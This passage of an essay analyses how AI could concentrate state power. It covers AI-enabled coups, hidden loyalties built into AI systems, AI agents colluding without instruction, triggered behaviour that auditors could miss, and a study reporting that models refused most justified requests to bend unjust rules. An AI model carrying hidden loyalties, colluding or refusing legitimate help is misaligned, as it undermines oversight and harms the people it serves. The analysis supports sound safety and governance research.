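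Olson's ruler, who provides public goods only to increase what he can tax, shows how this could work. In the earlier example, he spent 6.25 on them and his subjects kept 12.5. Suppose AI halves the value of people's work, so that potential output falls from 20√*G* to 10√*G*. The ruler's best spending then falls to 1.6, and his subjects keep only 3.1. They lose three quarters of their income rather than half, because the ruler also has much less reason to invest in them.

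Oil wealth, the usual analogy, gives a government income that doesn't come from taxes, but it doesn't make people's work less valuable. If the same ruler receives 100 units of oil money a year and his subjects are as productive as before, he still gains by spending 6.25 on public goods. Resource-rich states therefore show what happens when a government stops depending on its people's taxes, but not what happens when people's work loses its value.

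Researchers disagree even on the narrower question of whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting countries tend to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen then reanalysed those data and found a harmful effect only since about 1980, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries. That timing fits the argument, because most of the money went straight to rulers only after nationalisation.

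Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue for its citizens. Young children are more likely to die in Equatorial Guinea than in Ghana, which is much poorer. Qatar's rulers need little tax from their citizens, yet give them free health care and well-paid government jobs. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and have no vote. The state needs the foreigners' labour far more than the citizens', but treats the citizens much better. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the rulers still need citizens as officials and loyal supporters, and that AI might change this too. But a state that needs people can also coerce them, as the Dutch did in Java.

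The evidence on soldiers is similar. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and in 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, partly in recognition of their service. Prussia and Russia had conscripted men for generations without giving parliament control of the government. Many democracies have since ended conscription, as the United States did in 1973, and remained democracies.

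Courts depend on people too, and people can apply the law less harshly than it is written. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief. An AI court would apply the threshold as written unless its designers had allowed for mercy. But juries mostly show mercy to people they sympathise with. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the killers of Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old, and the men later admitted the murder to a magazine.

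Retired people are the best evidence that elections can protect those a state does not need. They don't fight or run offices, and they pay less tax than workers, yet pensions are the largest item of social spending in most rich democracies. Pensioners vote, and so do workers who expect to retire. However, pensioners live among soldiers, officials and taxpayers who would resist a government that cancelled elections. No known democracy has had almost all its people in the pensioners' position.

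A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to a related argument, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether civilisation was organised around human flourishing even before AI. The history of early states and colonies supports that doubt. Being useful to a state has never guaranteed good treatment, and some people who were not useful have been treated well. The argument is strongest as a warning about constraints on the state, such as elections and courts, because the people who defend them have so far included people whose work the state could not do without.

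### States that become too strong or too weak

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They think AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. A government could become a "despotic Leviathan" by using AGI to watch and control everyone. Or private groups could gain so much from AGI that the state lost its legitimacy and could no longer govern, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

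Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to take over the decisions that individual officials now make case by case, reshape agencies around whole automated systems, and change how voters express their wishes. Australia has already experienced a small version of the first change. When staff there stopped looking into most mismatched records, they lost the chance to notice when a debt was false.

In corridor theory, a slow increase in state power gives citizens time to respond, so the speed at which governments adopt AI matters. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear process for following up. A government that adopts AI this slowly may fall behind private companies before it becomes dangerous to its citizens.

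The English East India Company is an example of a private organisation that outgrew the states around it. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. It taxed and governed much of India for the benefit of its shareholders and officials, and it kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769–70, which killed millions. Parliament began passing laws to control the Company in 1773, but the Crown did not take over its territories until 1858. This supports the fear of private power, but the Company was effectively a despotic state for the Indians it ruled, and the British state remained strong enough to restrain it eventually.

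Because AGI could cause failure in either direction, almost any bad outcome would fit the theory. Predicting which side will gain capability faster would be more informative, for example by comparing how quickly police investigators and defence lawyers adopt AI. The two failures can also occur together. Mann thought that democratic states were weak towards dominant groups and strong towards everyone else, and a government could use AI to monitor welfare claimants easily but be unable to regulate the company that supplied the system.

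### Seizing power with few helpers

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of influence, while Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a sudden one in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone who seized power in the past needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later bought. A small group could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

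Needing wide cooperation is a major obstacle to a plot because anyone who joins might expose it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 20 people then has an 82% chance of staying secret. With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in 20,000. If AI systems could do the work of 980 of those 1,000 people, the chance would rise to 82%.

Coups have rarely needed thousands of active plotters, however. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Usually a small group of officers acts, and everyone else has to decide whether to go along. If enough people refuse, the coup can fail. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up within days. In December 2024, South Korea's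 president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The troops were reluctant to use force, and the legislators who got inside voted the decree down within hours.

Refusing an order doesn't stop rulers who can find someone else to carry it out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and in June the army cleared the streets, killing hundreds of people or more. An AI workforce would make replacement easier still, because copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, whereas soldiers decide somewhat separately. If the model refuses, the rulers' plan fails completely, but anyone who can retrain the model can overcome the refusal in all the copies at once.

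Davidson and colleagues' argument is stronger than the claim that states will stop serving people they don't need, because much of the historical evidence supports its premise that rulers depend on subordinates who may disobey. It is uncertain whether governments will automate their armies and police completely enough to end that dependence, and whether they will let one person control the automated forces.

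### Making a whole society more competent

Raymond Douglas, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, has also argued that greater competence could be the solution. Hardly anyone wants humanity to destroy itself, so Douglas reasons that if it does, it will be because people failed to understand a danger, cooperate against it or steer the institutions responsible. AI could help people do all three. Beyond some threshold, a society might reason and coordinate well enough to deal with each new danger as it arises. Douglas suggests that reaching this threshold may deserve even higher priority than technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.

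Douglas wants to raise decision quality, in terms of Vaintrob's formula, for nearly everyone, hoping that most people's aims are good enough. The plan also assumes that useful AI tools become cheap and widespread before the most dangerous AI arrives. A rapid series of breakthroughs could leave too little time for that.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a 2026 series from the research organisation Forethought, describes what such tools might look like. Some would trace where a claim came from or warn that a speaker is often wrong. Others would help people think through a decision or reach an agreement. The table pairs four of the proposals with past failures they might have reduced and ways someone could misuse them.

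| Tool | What it would do | Failure it might have reduced | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on demand | Estimate how likely an event is, as well as the best human forecasters | Grain quotas based on old harvests in China | Predicting and preventing protests |
| Automated investigation | Gather and compare public records | Robodebt victims who did not know that others had won their appeals | Finding dissidents |
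| Automated negotiation | AI delegates look for a deal that suits both sides | Conflicts in which both sides lose | Fixing prices |
| Structured transparency | Let citizens check an institution without exposing private data | Undisclosed uses of Dutch fraud scores | An institution choosing which records the checker sees |

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, an early AI mediator that uses people's opinions on a divisive issue to draft a statement the group might accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. These results are encouraging, but the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas parties to a real negotiation have reasons to mislead the mediator.

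One reader of Douglas's proposal objected that people in 1980 might have expected the internet to improve public reasoning far more than it has. Once companies began to optimise social media for attention, they found that anger kept people reading. Another reader feared that better tools would produce a few well-coordinated factions, each confident and wrong about something important. Vietnam's well-organised villages, which had both clinics and guerrilla squads, are a small example of coordination serving both peace and war. A third objection was that the easiest way to make a society coherent is to put a dictator in charge, so coherence by itself cannot be the goal.

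Forethought accepts that criminals, price-fixing companies and coup plotters could use coordination tools, particularly confidential ones. It still expects some of these tools to do more good than harm, because the rest of society could also use them to organise against such groups. AI systems may also collude without anyone asking them to. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), AI agents can develop collusive strategies like those of human firms, and the remedies for human collusion may be hard to apply to software that people can copy or modify. For example, competition authorities offer leniency to the first company that confesses. This works because a company fears punishment and distrusts its partners, which may not be true of two copies of the same model.

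#### Public knowledge as a defence

Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, gives reasons to think that better public knowledge would make it harder for a few people to take power. Most people lose when power becomes concentrated. If they understood this, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a majority in parliament. Courts and legislators would also be more willing to resist, because they respond to public opinion. Some tools would help even if only journalists or lawyers used them. Hadshar deliberately presents only the favourable case, but mentions that a powerful enough executive could ignore public opinion.

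The history of coups gives the claim some support. Naunihal Singh studied coups in Ghana and argued that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters seize the radio station to make their victory look certain. Information can defeat a plot in the same way. When Spanish officers held parliament hostage in February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose them, and the coup collapsed.

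But the king's broadcast worked because soldiers were listening and could still change sides. Broadcasting the truth would not affect an army of machines that obeyed the plotters. Better public knowledge is therefore most useful before automation goes that far, while people can still vote on automation, strike against it or refuse to build it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people may become less able to understand what is happening and act in their own interests if AI advances very quickly or power-seekers degrade public information.

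The trials on informing voters are another reason for caution, since they found no average effect on how people voted. The proposed tools would be more personal and persistent than a leaflet about a politician's record, but nobody has shown that this makes enough difference. The tools may be most useful where people already have a right they struggle to exercise. For instance, Australian benefit claimants could appeal, and an assistant that explained income averaging and drafted the appeal would have helped many of them.

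### AI officials that refuse orders

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, their designers could try to preserve the ability of humans in those roles to refuse orders by building it into the AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The proposal follows the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders has still broken the law. This rule stops employers from using their staff to escape responsibility.

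Such an AI would help most against someone who tries to seize power before changing the law. It should refuse orders like those to seize the South Korean parliament or help overturn an American election. It would help much less against a government that changes the law first, as the Nazis did. Even then, the law may be unclear. In March 1933, after the Communist deputies had been arrested or driven into hiding, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws by itself. An AI official would have had to judge whether that vote was valid, because the legality of every later order depended on it.

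Obeying the law can also make an AI turn away people harmed by a bad law. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how 18 versions of models from seven families respond when users ask for help getting around a rule. Some of its 1,290 invented cases involved fair rules, and others involved rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In one case, a journalist asks for help evading an authoritarian government's censorship.

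The models refused 75.4% of the requests in which the user had a good reason to break the rule. They recognised the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, so failure to understand the problem doesn't explain most of the refusals. Many of the rules came from landlords, schools or employers, and another AI model judged the answers, so the exact percentage is weak evidence of how models would behave under a dictatorship. The models are also several months old, and newer ones may respond differently. The pattern is still worrying, because an assistant that refused to help anyone break the law would have refused to help the families who illegally hid Jews from deportation in the occupied Netherlands.

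An AI could instead follow a standard above national law. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people already expect this of soldiers, who should question or override an order to harm innocent civilians, but that people often disagree about where the limits should lie. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that in some cases a properly aligned AI clearly should not comply with an oppressive law. But it warns that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, and suggests international human rights law as a possible standard.

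That standard would cover the worst cases, since the 1948 Genocide Convention forbids what the German authorities did in 1941. It would be harder to apply when an official cancels a ration card by mistake, or when a government denies what it is doing. Such a government would also control much of the information an AI official received.

Any built-in refusal also lasts only as long as the people who control the model want it to. A government that can change the law can probably train its own models or order a company to retrain existing ones. When Friedrich Lehmann took people off transports in Frankfurt, his superiors could not remove his reluctance in this way. Refusal by AI officials could therefore delay or expose an abuse, but it is poor protection against a government that has time to prepare.

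### Divided control, equal tools and outside audit

One check that does not depend on an AI's own judgement is to prevent any single person from controlling all the systems a government uses. The army, the tax office and the courts could use models from different developers, and any change to a model could require approval from more than one branch of government. A hidden loyalty in one model would then not affect the others. Divided control helped in 2020, when the American president could not order state election officials to change their results, because they did not work for him.

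Dividing an administration also makes it more expensive, because it needs several systems instead of one, and slower, because its agencies cannot easily share information. The division protects people only if different and somewhat independent groups control the parts. Germany's municipalities were separate organisations, but by 1941 the same party controlled all of them.

A second approach is to give citizens tools as good as the government's. An AI assistant could read every new regulation, compare thousands of benefit decisions and help people appeal. But equal access may not produce equal results. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) predicts that large businesses will do best in automated negotiations because they can use the technology more skilfully and exploit what the other side still doesn't know. Citizens will face the same problem with a government that holds records they cannot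 see. Better tools help them most if they also have a right to the records and a court that can act on what they find.

The best evidence is for outside audits. In 2007 Benjamin Olken published an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that went missing by 8 percentage points, while inviting more villagers to monitor the project made little difference on average. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2008 that when the federal government published audits of randomly chosen municipalities, voters were less likely to re-elect corrupt mayors, especially where a local radio station could report the results.

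These audits worked because a higher authority wanted honest results from the people below it. Nobody stands above a national government in the same way. Its auditors need their own legal powers, their own staff and direct access to the systems, so that officials cannot mislead them as they misled the Australian Ombudsman. Auditors of AI would also have to check for behaviour that appears only in rare situations, such as when one particular person gives an order, and they can never test every situation.

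Each of these checks depends on people willing to enforce it. The checks are easier to establish before a government automates the institutions that would enforce them, because a leader who already controls a loyal AI workforce has little reason to accept a new auditor.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how far AI should take over decision-making. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having said earlier that "life-critical" decisions should pass to AI. He had also said people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they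 made them less well.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman's colleague Dean Ball had been making a related argument since October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a lecture in which Ball said that many people in the industry think AI will inevitably take control of governments and companies, whether or not they think that would be good. Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

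Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination any more than it would justify autocracy. He distinguished letting AI govern a society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft took Amodei's side.

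Williams (2026) rejected Amodei's disavowal in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for a handover to AI was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Lovely (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the larger problem is that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. That objection applies equally to Amodei's rivals. It is uncertain how common support for a handover is. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who disliked the idea of rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option after superintelligence, which is closer to resignation than to support.

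All these leaders say that people should remain in control of society while AI does more of its work, so their public positions are closer than the argument suggests. The hard cases fall between tasks and decisions about how to govern. The Dutch model's task was to choose which benefit applications to check, but the result mattered as much to many families as any law. A government could give AI thousands of such tasks, each for a good reason, and find that together they amounted to a policy no official understood.

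"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. If one leader controls every AI official, AI is fully under human control, but the public has lost control of the state. An AI that refuses some of that leader's orders gives the public some protection, but it also lets a machine, or the company that trained it, veto a human decision. Allowing a court to review and overrule the AI's refusals would reduce both dangers, as long as the court remained independent.

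### The cost of institutions that stay incompetent

Supporters of giving AI more authority argue that if it can make a life-saving decision better than any person, refusing to let it decide causes deaths. The same argument applies to every improvement in institutions. According to the United Nations, about 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, most of them from causes that medicine can prevent or treat. Doctors had a smallpox vaccine from 1796, but the disease killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization organised the campaign that eradicated it in the 1970s. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, so even a state with very few constraints on its rulers could use its competence to save lives abroad.

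These deaths are easy to overlook because they happen every year and no official orders them. A calculation can compare them with the risk of abuse. Suppose a more capable administration would save 20,000 lives a year, but would add two million deaths if a murderous government took control of it. If the chance of such a takeover is 1% a year, or about 40% over fifty years, the expected deaths equal the lives saved. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the improvement saves ten times as many lives as the expected number of deaths it adds.

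The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the risk as fixed. If the new capacity also makes a takeover more likely, as the release hypothesis implies, the case for building that capacity weakens. The calculation also assumes that the murderous government eventually falls, as the Nazi government did after twelve years. If AI let such a government hold power indefinitely, the harm would have no obvious limit, and even a tiny risk could outweigh the benefits. Much of the disagreement about AI in government depends on whether such permanent rule is possible. History cannot settle that question, because every past regime has depended on people who aged, quarrelled and sometimes disobeyed.

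Staying incompetent would also be dangerous. Poland placed strong constraints on its king, but its state was weak and its neighbours partitioned it. A government that rejects capable AI may be unable to supervise the companies that build it, detect an attack or resist a state that uses it freely. Incompetence can also make abuse worse, as it did in China's famine.
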